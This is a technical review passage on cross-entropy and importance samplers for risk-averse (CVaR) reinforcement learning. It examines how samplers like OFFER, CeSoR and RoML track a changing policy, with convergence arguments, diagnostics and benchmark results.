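The gains are convincing evidence for over-sampling but weaker evidence for tracking, since Ciosek and Whiteson did not compare OFFER with a fixed proposal. Setting the rare event's probability to 80% by hand might have worked as well on the first two versions of mountain car. Each task also had one dominant hazard from the start, so the sampler never had to move from a solved hazard to a new one.

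### Whether a poor proposal only slows learning

Ciosek and Whiteson prove that OFFER's policy converges to a local optimum. The result holds for any proposal that meets their conditions, learned or not, and they conclude that a poor proposal "will only slow convergence, not prevent it". They argue that the weights make each policy gradient correct on average, whichever proposal produced the episode. The errors then average out if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

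Even if a stale proposal only slows learning, the slowdown can more than cancel what over-sampling gained. Suppose training on mountain car shrinks the gradients in rare episodes from 1,000 times the ordinary size to 100 times and then 10 times, while the proposal stays at 91% rare episodes. The lower three rows of the table give the number of episodes each sampling method needs for the same precision, as a multiple of what the best proposal needs at that stage. These figures are for a policy near an optimum, where the average gradient is close to zero.

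| Gradient size, rare relative to ordinary | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best share of rare episodes | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Natural sampling | 83 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Stale proposal | 1 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Stale proposal with 20% reference samples | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In the middle column, the stale proposal is still far better than natural sampling, but in the last column it needs more than five times as many episodes. Ordinary episodes supply most of the gradient there but make up only 9% of the data, and each carries a weight of 11.

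Papini, Manganini and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling*, derived the general cost of a mismatched sampler. Applied to contexts, their formula puts the extra variance at

$$Z_\theta^2 \sum_c \frac{\left(q^*_\theta(c) - q(c)\right)^2}{q(c)},$$

where $Z_\theta = \sum_c p(c)\,G_\theta(c)$ is the typical gradient size averaged over natural conditions. Because of the $q(c)$ in the denominator, sampling a context too rarely can cost far more than sampling it too often.

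That asymmetry may also mean that the convergence proof does not apply. Two of its nine conditions are that the proposal is nowhere zero and that the weighted gradient has bounded moments, meaning that for some $\delta > 0$ the average of $\|wg\|^{2+\delta}$ stays below a fixed limit. The second condition is slightly stronger than finite variance, and the first does not guarantee it. For example, the overly narrow Gaussian proposals that Lorek and colleagues guard against are positive everywhere but can violate the second condition.

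With a finite list of contexts and a fixed proposal, the moments are finite but can be enormous. If fog makes up 1% of natural episodes and the proposal draws it once in a million, each fog episode has a weight of 10,000, and fog contributes 10,000 times as much to the average of $\|wg\|^2$ as it would under natural sampling. OFFER also keeps changing the proposal, and its algorithm has no equivalent of Frank and colleagues' $\delta$ to stop a probability from shrinking further, so there may be no single bound on the moments for the whole run.

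The variance objective discourages small probabilities only in contexts where gradients are currently large. While the agent handles fog well and its gradients there are tiny, cutting fog's probability barely increases the variance. If a later update undoes the skill, the gradients there become large, but fog's probability is already tiny. OFFER can't respond until it draws fog, because both of its updates use only contexts from the proposal. If fog comes up once in a million draws, that may take longer than any training run.

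Drawing a share $\nu$ of the samples from the reference distribution removes most of this danger, because it caps the mixture weights at $1/\nu$. The average of $\|wg\|^2$ is then at most $1/\nu$ times its value under natural sampling, or five times when $\nu$ is 20%. If the gradients have bounded moments, so do the weighted gradients, and the claim that a poor proposal only slows learning holds, with a known limit on the slowdown. Clipping also bounds the weights, but it changes the objective.

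Another of the theorem's conditions is harder to satisfy. Ciosek and Whiteson assume that the objective, written as a penalty to minimise, is convex in some region around a local optimum, and that the policy never leaves it. Policies built from neural networks usually have many local optima, and the proposal can influence which one a run reaches. One fog episode with a weight of 10,000 could throw the policy out of its region. If a run happens to draw no fog episodes, the policy trains as though fog did not exist, even though the average over all possible runs is correct. So when the theorem's conditions don't hold, a stale proposal can affect the policy that training produces, as well as how long training takes.

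The proof also shows that the proposal converges, but only because the policy has stopped changing, which fixes the objective in step 3 and lets Adam settle. The same argument would show that the policy converges even if $\phi$ never changed. The theorem therefore allows for a sampler that lags behind the policy throughout training and catches up only after the policy has converged.

### Later samplers for a changing policy

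Several more recent papers apply OFFER's variance objective to the agent's actions instead of the environment. Their methods collect data with a behaviour policy that takes informative actions more often than the policy being trained, and they correct for the difference with importance weights.

Papini and colleagues refit the behaviour policy before every policy update. In the version they analyse, they use one batch of episodes from the current policy only for the refit, which applies the cross-entropy method with gradient sizes as weights. They compute the update from a second batch, a fixed share of which also comes from the current policy. The refits keep the sampler up to date and the fixed share bounds the importance weights, but in their main result half of all episodes go to the refit. The number of episodes needed grows with the required precision at the same rate as in ordinary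 policy-gradient training, though with a different variance term that can be smaller. They guarantee lower variance only when large gradients are rare enough. In their example, where one of two outcomes produces all the gradient, that outcome must have a probability below 10%.

*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) also chooses a behaviour policy while the main policy is improving, but aims to make estimates of return less noisy. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (Molaei, Paczolay and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the behaviour policy at every step from the current policy and a critic, which is a learned estimate of how good each action is. Over 2,500 iterations of 2,000 steps each, this method outperformed a standard one at balancing a pole and at making a simulated two-legged robot run. Neither task was built around a rare hazard,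 so the result shows little about tracking failures. The critic can also be out of date.

Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues (2025) address the weakness in OFFER's proof in *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling*. They note that importance sampling would be useless in practice if the decision (here, the policy) had to converge while the sampler was still far from its best setting. Their algorithm updates both in a single loop, and they prove that both converge without either having to settle first. In the long run, the algorithm is as precise as if it had used the best sampler for the final solution from the start.

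Unlike OFFER, the algorithm updates the sampler using a separate draw from the natural distribution, and uses draws from the proposal only for policy updates. A neglected hazard therefore keeps appearing in the sampler's data at its natural rate, as it would with reference samples. That rate is too low to help much with very rare hazards. Aolaritei and colleagues suggest using a second importance sampler for the draws that update the sampler, but they don't develop the idea.

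Their proof needs stronger assumptions than most reinforcement learning problems satisfy. The overall problem must be convex, and a single bound on the second moments must hold for every combination of policy and sampler, which rules out the runaway weights that OFFER's proof leaves possible. They also assume that the sampler's target settles quickly as the policy approaches its optimum. Specifically, the sampler's average update may differ from its average update at the optimum by at most a constant times the square of the policy's distance from the optimum. A task in which small policy changes near the optimum keep bringing back old hazards would violate that assumption.

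## CeSoR: a cross-entropy sampler with a moving target

OFFER draws every episode from its proposal, so a context that the proposal rarely samples can drop out of the data. CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), from Greenberg and colleagues' 2022 paper, prevents this by always drawing part of each batch from the natural distribution. It trains a policy to raise the CVaR of its returns, and after every batch it refits a cross-entropy sampler to the contexts in which the current policy did worst.

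The standard CEM assumes that it is searching for the tail of a fixed distribution. Greenberg and colleagues name two ways in which a learning agent breaks this assumption. First, as the policy improves, the cut-off for a bad episode rises, and so does the point at which the CEM should stop moving towards harder contexts. Second, the dangerous contexts themselves may change, and a sampler that has narrowed to part of the context space may never draw the new ones. Greenberg and colleagues use the reference samples to address both problems, and call the result a dynamic-target CEM.

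### One training step

In the main experiments each batch has $N = 400$ episodes. The share of reference samples, $\nu$, is 20%, and so is the share $\beta$ that the sampler uses for its refit while it is still searching. The target level $\alpha$ is 5% or 1%, depending on the task. One step of training then runs as follows:

1. Draw 80 contexts from the natural distribution $p$ and 320 from the current proposal $q_\phi$.
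2. Give each reference context a weight of 1 and each of the others the weight $p(c)/q_\phi(c)$, clipped to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Run one episode in each context with the current policy.
4. Set the sampler's cut-off to $\gamma = \max(\hat Q_\alpha^{\text{ref}},\ \hat Q_\beta^{\text{all}})$, where the first term is the $\alpha$-quantile of the 80 reference returns and the second is the $\beta$-quantile of all 400 returns.
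5. Refit the proposal by choosing the $\phi$ that maximises $\sum_i w_i \log q_\phi(c_i)$ over the episodes with returns at or below $\gamma$.
6. Update the policy on the worst share $\alpha'$ of episodes, where $\alpha'$ starts at 100% and falls to $\alpha$ during training.

The sampler tracks the failure region mainly through the maximum in step 4. At the start the proposal equals the natural distribution, so the batch's 20% quantile is higher than the reference samples' 5% quantile. The maximum is therefore the 20% quantile, which gives the refit 80 episodes instead of about 20. As the proposal moves towards harder contexts, more of the batch falls below the reference quantile. Once more than 80 episodes fall below it, the reference quantile becomes the larger of the two, and the sampler targets the true tail.

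The same rule works in reverse. If the agent masters the hazard that the proposal favours, the sampled episodes stop being unusually bad, and fewer than 80 fall below the reference quantile. The rule then goes back to selecting the worst 20% of the batch, and the search restarts from there without anyone having to notice that the hazard has changed or reset the sampler by hand.

The reference quantile is a rough estimate. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it is about the fourth-worst of 80 returns, and with $\alpha$ at 1%, it is roughly the worst. On average, 1.2% of natural episodes do worse than the worst of 80, but nine times in ten the share lies between 0.06% and 3.7%. The sampler's estimate of where the worst 1% begins can therefore change considerably between batches even if the policy doesn't.

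There are two obvious ways to make the quantile estimate less noisy. One is to use all 400 episodes with importance weights, which is how Greenberg's package, as described on PyPI, handles a changing score. The other is to average over time. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) train on every episode but truncate any return above a cap. The ideal cap is the $\alpha$-quantile of the best possible policy. Since that is unknown, they move the cap part of the way towards the current policy's quantile after each update. In their maze experiments it moves a fifth of the way, which closes about two thirds of a gap in five updates. The resulting estimate is smoother than CeSoR's, which is recomputed from each batch, but it lags behind the policy.

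### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues designed their first benchmark so that the policy with the best average return and the policy with the best CVaR take different routes to a goal. One route is a short path through a guarded zone, and the other is a long way round. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. The agent also loses one point for each of its first 32 steps.

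An agent on the short path loses an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per trip to the guard, a small enough loss that this path still has the better mean. The worst 5% of trips on the short path are the quarter of guarded trips with the largest fees, which start at about 44 points and average about 76. An agent that cares about the worst 5% should therefore take the long path.

GCVaR, the standard method for CVaR, did not find it. During training the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes had good returns, so none of them entered the worst 5% on which the policy trains. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in the worst episodes, and these all had the same return, −32. The policy update weights each episode by the difference between its return and the 5% cut-off.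 That difference was zero for all of these episodes, so the policy stopped changing. Larger batches don't help, because the good episodes stay outside the worst 5% however many there are.

Soft risk, the other half of CeSoR, deals with this by training on all episodes at first and narrowing to the worst ones later. At step $m$ of $M$, the policy trains on the worst

$$\alpha' = \max\!\left(\alpha,\ 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{\rho M}\right),$$

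with $\rho$ at 80%. In the maze, where $M$ is 250 and $\alpha$ is 5%, the share falls from 100% to about 53% at step 100 and reaches 5% at step 200. Greenberg and colleagues tested each half of the algorithm without the other:

| Agent | Cross-entropy sampler | Soft risk | Outcome in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCVaR | No | No | Blind to its successes; does not learn the long path |
| CeR | Yes | No | The same |
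| SoR | No | Yes | Learns the short path |
| CeSoR | Yes | Yes | Learns the long path |

Their explanation is that soft risk lets the policy learn from successful episodes, and the sampler makes sure the policy compares the two paths under bad conditions. The claim about the sampler needs some care, because exact importance weights would cancel the over-sampling of the guard and leave the average policy update unchanged. A sampler with exact weights could make the updates less noisy, but on average it would train the same policy as SoR, which took the short path.

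The clip offers a more direct explanation. Suppose the proposal has a guard in 95% of episodes, with an average fee of 76. Episodes without a guard should then mostly have weights of about 16 or more, and the clip cuts them to 5. Episodes with very high fees should have weights well below 0.2, and the clip raises them to 0.2. Together these changes make the average fee on the short path appear to be more than 20 points, instead of 6.4. Greenberg and colleagues describe the clip as a measure for numerical stability, but on these numbers it is also the reason the sampler's bias toward high-fee episodes affects the policy while $\alpha'$ is still high. Replacing the clipped weights with exact ones might lose the result.

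Mead and colleagues later made the maze harder by removing its 32-step limit. Under that limit, an agent that keeps wandering loses only 32 points, which is better in the worst 5% of cases than taking the short path. Without it, wandering for a whole episode of 161 steps brings a large penalty, and learning can stall at the short path. All six of their runs with return capping still learned the long path, while none of the six with the standard CVaR method reached the goal. A stronger version of that method, built on PPO, found the long path twice and the short path once, and failed to reach the goal three times.

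Return capping lets an agent solve the maze without a hazard sampler or any other control over contexts, so CeSoR's success there is better evidence about blindness to success than about tracking. Mead and colleagues also argue that a soft-risk schedule can leave the policy stuck at the risk-neutral solution when the risk-averse solution is far from it. This happened to SoR in the original maze, and adding the sampler fixed it. Whether the sampler would also fix it in the harder maze is an open question, because they did not include CeSoR among their baselines and left combining it with return capping to future work.

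Other researchers have used the maze without the sampler. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a risk-averse baseline found the long path in 60% of runs when the guard was present 15% of the time, but in only 30% when it was present 10% of the time. A method that explores more optimistically found the path in 100% and 80% of runs, respectively. Both did worse when the guard was rarer, which is the situation a sampler like CeSoR's is for. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses a grid version of the maze to test planners that search ahead through possible outcomes. Two planners that model the whole distribution of returns almost eliminated severe encounters with the guard, while the usual planners had about 60 each.

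The sampler needs a simulator whose random events the trainer can set, which limits its use. Luo and Delage (2026) leave it out of their comparison in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* for this reason. They get more out of each batch by learning the quantiles of future returns, because they can use every episode to do so, including those with high returns.

### How the sampler moved in the maze

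The maze sampler has two parameters, the probability that a guard is present and the average fee, which start at 0.2 and 32. Each refit sets them to the weighted averages of guard presence and fee over the kept episodes. If an agent always takes the short path, the sampler should match the true tail after two refits. In the first batch, the worst 20% of episodes are the ones with a guard, so the refit raises the guard's probability to nearly 1 and leaves the average fee at 32. In the second batch, nearly all the episodes have a guard, and about a quarter of them fall below the reference quantile. Refitting to that quarter raises the average fee to about 76, which equals the average in the true tail.

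With exact weights, the average fee would then stay at 76. But the refit uses the clipped weights from step 2. At this proposal, almost every episode in the tail has a true weight below 0.2. Clipping raises these weights to 0.2, so they no longer correct for the over-sampling of high fees. The next refit would move the average fee to about 116, and the one after that to about 150. If the agent kept taking the short path, the sampler would train it against fees much larger than those in its actual worst 5%.

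In the experiment, the agent stopped taking the short path. Greenberg and colleagues report that the sampler chose high guard costs early in training, then drifted back to the natural distribution once the agent had learned to avoid the guard. On the long path the guard doesn't affect the return, so the worst episodes are bad for other reasons, such as noise in the agent's movements. Their contexts are therefore a random selection, which resembles $p$ once the weights have corrected for the over-sampling, so refitting the sampler to them moves it back toward $p$.

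The drift back is the paper's clearest example of a sampler following a policy. The sampler stopped emphasizing a hazard that no longer mattered, without being instructed to. Greenberg and colleagues add that learning was essentially finished by then, so the loss of focus did no harm.

If the agent went back to the short path, the sampler would probably start to relearn the hazard within a batch or two. With the proposal back at the natural distribution, a guard is present in about 80 episodes in each batch of 400. If the agent strayed onto the short path one time in ten, it would meet the guard about eight times per batch, and many of those episodes would be among the worst. The sampler would react more slowly if the guard were rarer.

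### The driving game and the server task

In the second benchmark, the agent drives behind an erratic leader for 30 seconds and has to stay close without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds the leader drives straight (35% probability), accelerates (30%), decelerates (24.8%), changes lane (10%) or brakes hard (0.2%). The agent sees the leader's position and speed with a delay of 0.7 seconds. The context is the leader's sequence of 20 actions, and the sampler controls the five probabilities. The target is the worst 1% of episodes, and training runs for 500 steps.

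CeSoR cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. GCVaR failed to learn a reasonable policy and did worse on CVaR than ordinary training for the average return. The CeSoR agent stayed farther from the leader, used the accelerator and brake slightly less often, and had none of the rare accidents that the agent trained for the average return still had.

Here the sampler kept over-sampling the leader's turns and hard braking instead of returning to the natural distribution, and the average return of its episodes came to match the CVaR of natural episodes. This makes sense because the leader's behaviour matters under any driving style, whereas the guard is irrelevant to an agent that takes the long path. An agent that keeps its distance crashes less, but its worst drives are still the ones in which the leader turns or brakes.

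The target also moves in this task because Greenberg and colleagues gradually lengthen the episodes during training, starting at 6 seconds to get learning started. A 6-second episode contains four leader actions and has a 0.8% chance of a hard brake, compared with about 4% for a full episode. A sampler fitted to the short episodes would therefore be out of date later even if the agent's driving had not changed.

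The importance weight of a drive is the product of 20 ratios, one for each action, so even moderate over-sampling produces extreme weights. Suppose the proposal raises the chance of a hard brake from 0.2% to 2% per action and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. A third of the drives then contain a hard brake. A drive with exactly one has a weight of 0.14, which is below the clip's floor of 0.2, and a drive with two has a weight of about 0.014. The clip therefore gives drives with two hard brakes about 14 times their correct weight.

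In the third benchmark, the agent decides how many servers to run to handle user requests, balancing the cost of servers against the time users wait. Requests arrive at a constant rate except for rare, sudden peaks, and the sampler controls how often the peaks occur. The CeSoR agent ran five servers by default and added more when a peak arrived. The agent trained to maximize average return ran four and did worse during peaks, while the GCVaR agent always ran eight. CeSoR improved the CVaR considerably and lost less average return than GCVaR did.

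The sampler fit the tail poorly in this task, which Greenberg and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of distribution family. Changing how often peaks occur makes bad episodes more common, but it cannot reproduce the specific patterns of the worst episodes. The policy improved anyway, which is encouraging for cases where the family must be chosen without knowing the hazard. It also means that a good final policy does not prove that the sampler tracked its target.

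### Diagnosing a sampler that lags

Greenberg and colleagues check the sampler by comparing the average return of the sampled episodes with the CVaR of the reference episodes. A perfect sampler would draw only from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of natural episodes, so the two would be equal. If the sampled average is higher, the sampled contexts are too easy for the current policy, and if it is lower, they are too hard.

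It is useful to put the gap on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{\bar R_{p} - \bar R_{q}}{\bar R_{p} - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha},$$

where $\bar R_p$ is the average return of the reference episodes, $\bar R_q$ is that of the sampled ones, and the CVaR comes from the reference episodes too. Natural sampling scores 0 and a perfect sampler scores 1. In the driving game the score came close to 1.

A low score can have several causes. The sampler may be lagging behind the policy, the family of distributions may be unable to reproduce the tail, as in the server task, or the contexts may no longer affect the return. The last of these happens in the late stages of the maze, where the right proposal is the natural distribution and a score near 0 is correct. Freezing the policy and running the sampler for several more batches separates the first cause from the other two. If the score rises, the sampler was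 behind. If it stays low, a faster sampler would not have helped, and comparing returns in the same context over repeated episodes shows whether the context still matters.

A high score can also be misleading. Suppose half of the worst episodes involve ice and half involve fog, and the two are equally bad. A sampler that draws only ice episodes will have the right average return and a score of 1, but the agent will get almost no practice in fog. Detecting this requires looking at the contexts in the tail of the reference samples as well as their returns. With $\alpha$ at 1% and 80 reference samples, that tail is about one episode per batch, so the check has to pool many batches, and the policy changes between them.

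The second diagnostic is the effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted episodes would carry as much information as the weighted ones that the update uses:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the earlier example with two hazards, a natural batch of 400 has 1.7 failures on average after training. The stale proposal produces about 23, but their weights are uneven, so their effective sample size is about 17. The refitted proposal produces about 152 failures, with an effective sample size of about 86. When a sampler falls behind the policy, its effective sample size therefore drops, often while the raw number of bad episodes still looks adequate.

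The effective sample size works as a diagnostic only when it is computed from the original weights. If every weight is below the floor, clipping raises them all to 0.2, and the effective sample size becomes the raw count, which is 23 for the stale proposal and 152 for the refitted one. It then no longer reflects how uneven the original weights were. A trainer who clips weights for the policy update should keep the unclipped ones for the diagnostic.

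Greenberg and colleagues report that CeSoR's sampler substantially increased the useful data in each batch, though by less than exact sampling from the tail would.

### How fast the sampler has to be

The CEM is guaranteed to converge when its target is fixed. Greenberg and colleagues extend this guarantee to training, provided that the policy learns more slowly than the sampler. The target is then effectively stationary relative to the sampler, which converges to the best fit that its family of distributions allows.

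This is nearly the reverse of OFFER's result, which allows the sampler to be wrong throughout training. Under CeSoR's condition, the sampler is approximately right at every stage, as tracking requires. But the algorithm doesn't enforce this condition, which is only an assumption about the run. It refits the sampler once and updates the policy once per batch, regardless of their relative speeds.

The condition probably holds for common hazards, because a single refit can move the proposal a long way, while a policy update is a small step. In the maze arithmetic above, the sampler needed two refits to find the tail, in a run with 250 policy updates.

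*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies samplers that train a small model to predict how badly the agent will do on each task, then pick the tasks with the worst predictions. The model learns from the current policy's results, but the trainer uses it to choose tasks for the next policy, so it is always one update behind. CeSoR has the same delay because each refit uses returns from before the policy update.

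They prove that the average prediction error is at most the sum of two parts. One comes from having limited data and an imperfect model. The other is the error due to the delay, which is at most

$$L\,\eta\,G,$$

where $\eta$ is the policy's step size, $G$ is a limit on the size of its gradient, and $L$ measures how strongly a task's risk can respond to a change in the policy's parameters. More data reduces the first part but not the second.

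The same reasoning shows how long a sampler can wait before responding to changes in risk. Since the limit $L$ applies to every task, no task's risk can change by more than $L\eta G$ in one update, and the difference between two tasks can change by at most $2L\eta G$. If hazard A is currently worse than hazard B by $\Delta$, B cannot overtake A in fewer than $\Delta/(2L\eta G)$ updates, and halving the policy's step size doubles this minimum. A sampler that detects and responds to changes within that many updates will never have the two in the wrong order.

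The main difficulty with a rare hazard is observing it at all. CeSoR's refit responds at once to a bad reference episode, but if the hazard is rare enough, as in the earlier example, such an episode may not occur during a whole training run. Slowing down the policy would then be the only way to satisfy the condition, and that would lose much of what over-sampling was supposed to save. Wen and colleagues' bound has the same weakness, though less visibly, because its first part is an average over natural tasks. A model can be badly wrong about a task that makes up 0.1% of the distribution and still have a small average error.

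To remove the delay, Wen and colleagues train their model to predict the risk after the next update, using the most recent batch's results as evidence of how the policy is changing. If the model captures the direction of change, the remaining error due to the delay shrinks with the square of the step size. They also propose a third diagnostic, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty across tasks, which measures only how well the sampler orders the tasks. This correlation stayed higher throughout training with their method than with the older predictor.

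The agents also performed better. In a lunar landing task, the average return over the worst tenth of tasks was 266, against 252 with the older predictor and 186 with uniform sampling. For a simulated two-legged walker, the figures were −1.5, −28 and −34. On a simulated running robot, the improvement over the older predictor was within the margin of error. An ablation on the landing task bears most directly on lag. The older predictor still did worse when the researchers gave it the same three batches of history, so extra data does not explain the gain. A history of three batches also worked better than one of eight, as expected if results from earlier policies bias the sampler.

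CeSoR could not adopt this look-ahead unchanged, because it refits a distribution to observed episodes and has no model of how each context's risk is changing. But the experiments show that even a delay of one update, which the CeSoR paper treats as negligible, can do measurable harm.

### No benchmark opens a second hazard

Greenberg and colleagues added reference samples mainly for cases where the dangerous contexts change during training. But none of their three benchmarks has a second failure region that appears as the first disappears. The maze has one hazard, and after the agent learns to avoid it, no context matters much. The only hazard in the server task is a peak in demand. The driving game has at least two hazards, turning and hard braking, but the sampler kept over-sampling both, and Greenberg and colleagues report no shift in emphasis from one to the other.

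The experiments therefore show that a cross-entropy sampler can find a hazard, keep focusing on one that persists, and stop focusing on one that no longer matters. They don't test whether it can switch from one hazard to another in time to help. The practical benefit that Greenberg and colleagues report from the reference samples is a steadier estimate of the cut-off, which is the first of their two difficulties. For the second, the case for reference samples rests on the argument that they continue to cover every context, and on a calculation of how often a new hazard would appear.

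Adding a second guard to the maze would provide a test. This guard would stand on the long path in 1% of episodes and charge a very large fee. It would make no difference while the agent takes the short path. But once the agent learns to avoid the first guard by taking the long path, it would be exposed to the second, so removing one failure region would create another.

How CeSoR would handle a new hazard depends on details that the existing benchmarks don't test. In the maze, each feature of the context has its own parameter, so raising the first guard's probability doesn't lower the second's. The second should stay near its natural 1% in all 400 episodes as long as that guard has no effect on returns. In the driving game, the five action probabilities must add up to 1, so making braking more likely makes other actions less likely. A distribution family with separate parameters is therefore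 the safer choice if the trainer expects new hazards to appear.

Even then, a refit to 80 equally weighted episodes has a 45% chance of including none with the second guard. The weighted average would then set the guard's probability to zero, or barely above zero if the distribution family excludes zeros. Nearly all encounters with the guard would come from the reference samples, at a rate of 0.8 per batch.

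The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how well the sampler tracks failures. In the earlier two-hazard example, the agent fails in 0.42% of natural episodes after training. With $\alpha$ at 5%, those failures would make up only about a twelfth of the worst episodes, so the sampler would mostly target mediocre drives in ordinary conditions. Its proposal would barely change when the failures moved from A to B. With $\alpha$ at 0.5%, the proposal would follow the failures closely, but 80 reference samples are too few to estimate that cut-off, since most batches would contain no episode that bad.

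## RoML: an updating sampler against a frozen list of hard tasks

The CeSoR experiments show a sampler changing with its policy, but none of them stops the sampler while training continues. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) includes a comparison close to that. Greenberg and colleagues build the dynamic-target CEM into a second algorithm, RoML (Robust Meta RL), and compare it with a sampler that lists the hard tasks once and never revises the list.

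### An agent judged by its worst tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent for a family of related tasks. A task is a context that stays the same for several episodes, such as the mass of a robot's body or the type of road a car is on. The agent must infer its task from experience, so training teaches it how to adapt. In most of the experiments, the agent gets two episodes of 200 steps in each task.

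$V_\theta(c)$ is the agent's average return in task $c$. Ordinary meta-RL maximises the mean of $V_\theta(c)$ over all tasks, while RoML maximises its CVaR, the mean over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. CeSoR applies CVaR to single episodes, so an unlucky episode in an easy context counts towards its tail. RoML averages returns within each task first, so its objective includes even the good episodes from hard tasks and leaves out unlucky episodes from easy ones.

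### The tail moves, but the gradient needs no correction

Policy updates leave the task distribution $p(c)$ fixed but can change which tasks make up the tail. In one benchmark, a simulated humanoid walks with a body mass between half and double the normal value. Under RoML, it learned to lean forward so that gravity helped pull a heavy body along. Leaning forward could lift the heaviest bodies out of the worst 5%, and bodies that it doesn't help would then take their place.

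A gradient that ignores tasks entering and leaving the tail looks incomplete. Greenberg and colleagues prove that it isn't. If $\Omega_\theta$ is the set of tail tasks, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{\Omega_\theta} p(c)\,V_\theta(c)\,dc.$$

A policy update changes this integral in two ways, by changing the returns inside the tail and by moving the tail's edge. If returns vary continuously from task to task, every task on the edge has the same return, the quantile $Q_\alpha$. The tail always holds a probability of exactly $\alpha$, so as much probability leaves across the edge as enters. The edge therefore contributes $Q_\alpha$ times zero, which leaves

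$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{\Omega_\theta} p(c)\,\nabla V_\theta(c)\,dc,$$

the average gradient over the tasks that are in the tail now.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely tasks, and the fifth worst has a return of 40 and the sixth worst 41. An update that raises the fifth to 42 pushes it out of the worst five, and the sixth replaces it. A trainer who kept the old list would credit the update with 2 points on that task, but the total return of the worst five rose by only 1. If the update had raised the return by half a point, no tasks would have changed places and the two figures would agree. With a continuum of tasks, some always change places, but the resulting error shrinks faster than the step size.

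This cancellation fails when CVaR applies to episodes, because the policy determines how likely each bad episode is. The failure limits how policy-gradient methods can reduce noise, which they do by subtracting a baseline, usually a critic's prediction, from each return. For CVaR over episodes, only the quantile works as a baseline without biasing the gradient, and a wrong baseline can reverse the gradient's direction. For CVaR over tasks, any baseline that does not depend on the policy's parameters leaves the gradient unbiased, so RoML can run on top of modern meta-RL algorithms, which rely on critics.

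The theorem describes a small step from the current policy, using the current tail. A gradient computed over an old tail can also be unbiased, but it is the gradient of the return on tasks that used to be hard.

### Training on the proposal without weights

The direct way to use the theorem, which Greenberg and colleagues call CVaR-ML, is to draw tasks from the natural distribution and update the policy on the worst $\alpha$ fraction of each batch. This wastes most of the batch, as the usual CVaR method for episodes does. RoML instead draws tasks from the cross-entropy sampler's proposal and updates the policy on all of them.

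RoML does not apply importance weights to the sampled tasks when it updates the agent. Its robustness depends on leaving them out, because weights like OFFER's would undo the over-sampling and the agent would be maximising the ordinary mean again. If the proposal distribution matched the tail exactly, the unweighted average gradient over its tasks would be the CVaR gradient.

The sampler does use weights to refit the proposal and to estimate the cut-off from the whole batch, as in Greenberg's package on PyPI.

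Omitting the weights from the policy update changes what a stale proposal does. If a share $\nu$ of the batch consists of reference samples, the policy follows

$$\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\nabla V_\theta(c)\right] + (1-\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\nabla V_\theta(c)\right],$$

so the proposal $q$ is part of the objective. A lagging proposal therefore does more than add noise. It trains the agent for the wrong mixture of tasks, and more data would not average the error away. In the earlier example with two hazards, an unweighted update under the stale proposal counts A nine times as heavily as B, the same ratio that clipping the weights produced. Unweighted training also has consequences for whether sampler and policy settle down, which the section on cycling takes up.

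We can write the altered objective exactly for one method of training language models. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a model extra attempts at the mathematics problems it seldom solves. One of its schedules makes the number of attempts proportional to $1/s$, up to a cap, where $s$ is the model's success rate on the problem. Each attempt pushes the model along $\nabla s$ on average, so the total push is proportional to $\nabla s / s = \nabla \log s$, and training maximises the logarithm of the success rate rather than the rate itself. The method re-estimates $s$ for each batch. If it measured $s$ only once, the push would be $\nabla s/s_{\text{old}}$, and a problem the model used to solve one time in ten would keep five times the weight of one it used to solve half the time, even after the model had mastered both.

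### Eighteen comparisons

Greenberg and colleagues first tested RoML on a small navigation problem. An agent can reach its goal by a long covered route or over an exposed bridge, where rain makes it slip and sometimes fall. Each task is a different rain intensity, and $\alpha$ is 1%. VariBAD, the standard meta-RL algorithm they built RoML on here, learned to try the bridge. RoML and CVaR-ML both learned the long route, but RoML learned it much faster. As in the Guarded Maze, the sampler concentrated on the hazard, here heavy rain, in the first half of training, then returned gradually to the natural distribution once the agent stopped using the bridge.

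The main tests use simulated running and walking robots in 12 settings. The tasks vary the target speed or location, the body mass, or several physical properties at once. Greenberg and colleagues ran RoML on top of VariBAD in all 12 settings and on top of a second algorithm, PEARL, in six, with 30 random seeds each and $\alpha$ at 5%. RoML had a higher CVaR than the algorithm beneath it in all 18 comparisons, using the same hyperparameters. Some gains were negligible, such as the rise from 1,140 to 1,141 with PEARL in one setting. Others were substantial, such as the rise from 1,072 to 1,259 with VariBAD when the body mass of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, varied.

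The mean return improved slightly in five comparisons and fell in the other 13. The largest loss in points, from 1,655 to 1,437, came with PEARL when HalfCheetah's mass, head size and damping all varied. The CVaR in that comparison rose only from 800 to 808.

The main text gives $\nu = 0$ as the default share of reference samples. The appendix confirms zero for the navigation problem and a small regression test but gives 20% for all the robot experiments. All 18 comparisons therefore trained on a mixture in which a fifth of the tasks were natural. Because the update is unweighted, those tasks inform the sampler and also put a fifth of the objective on the ordinary mean. That may be one reason the mean return held up as well as it did.

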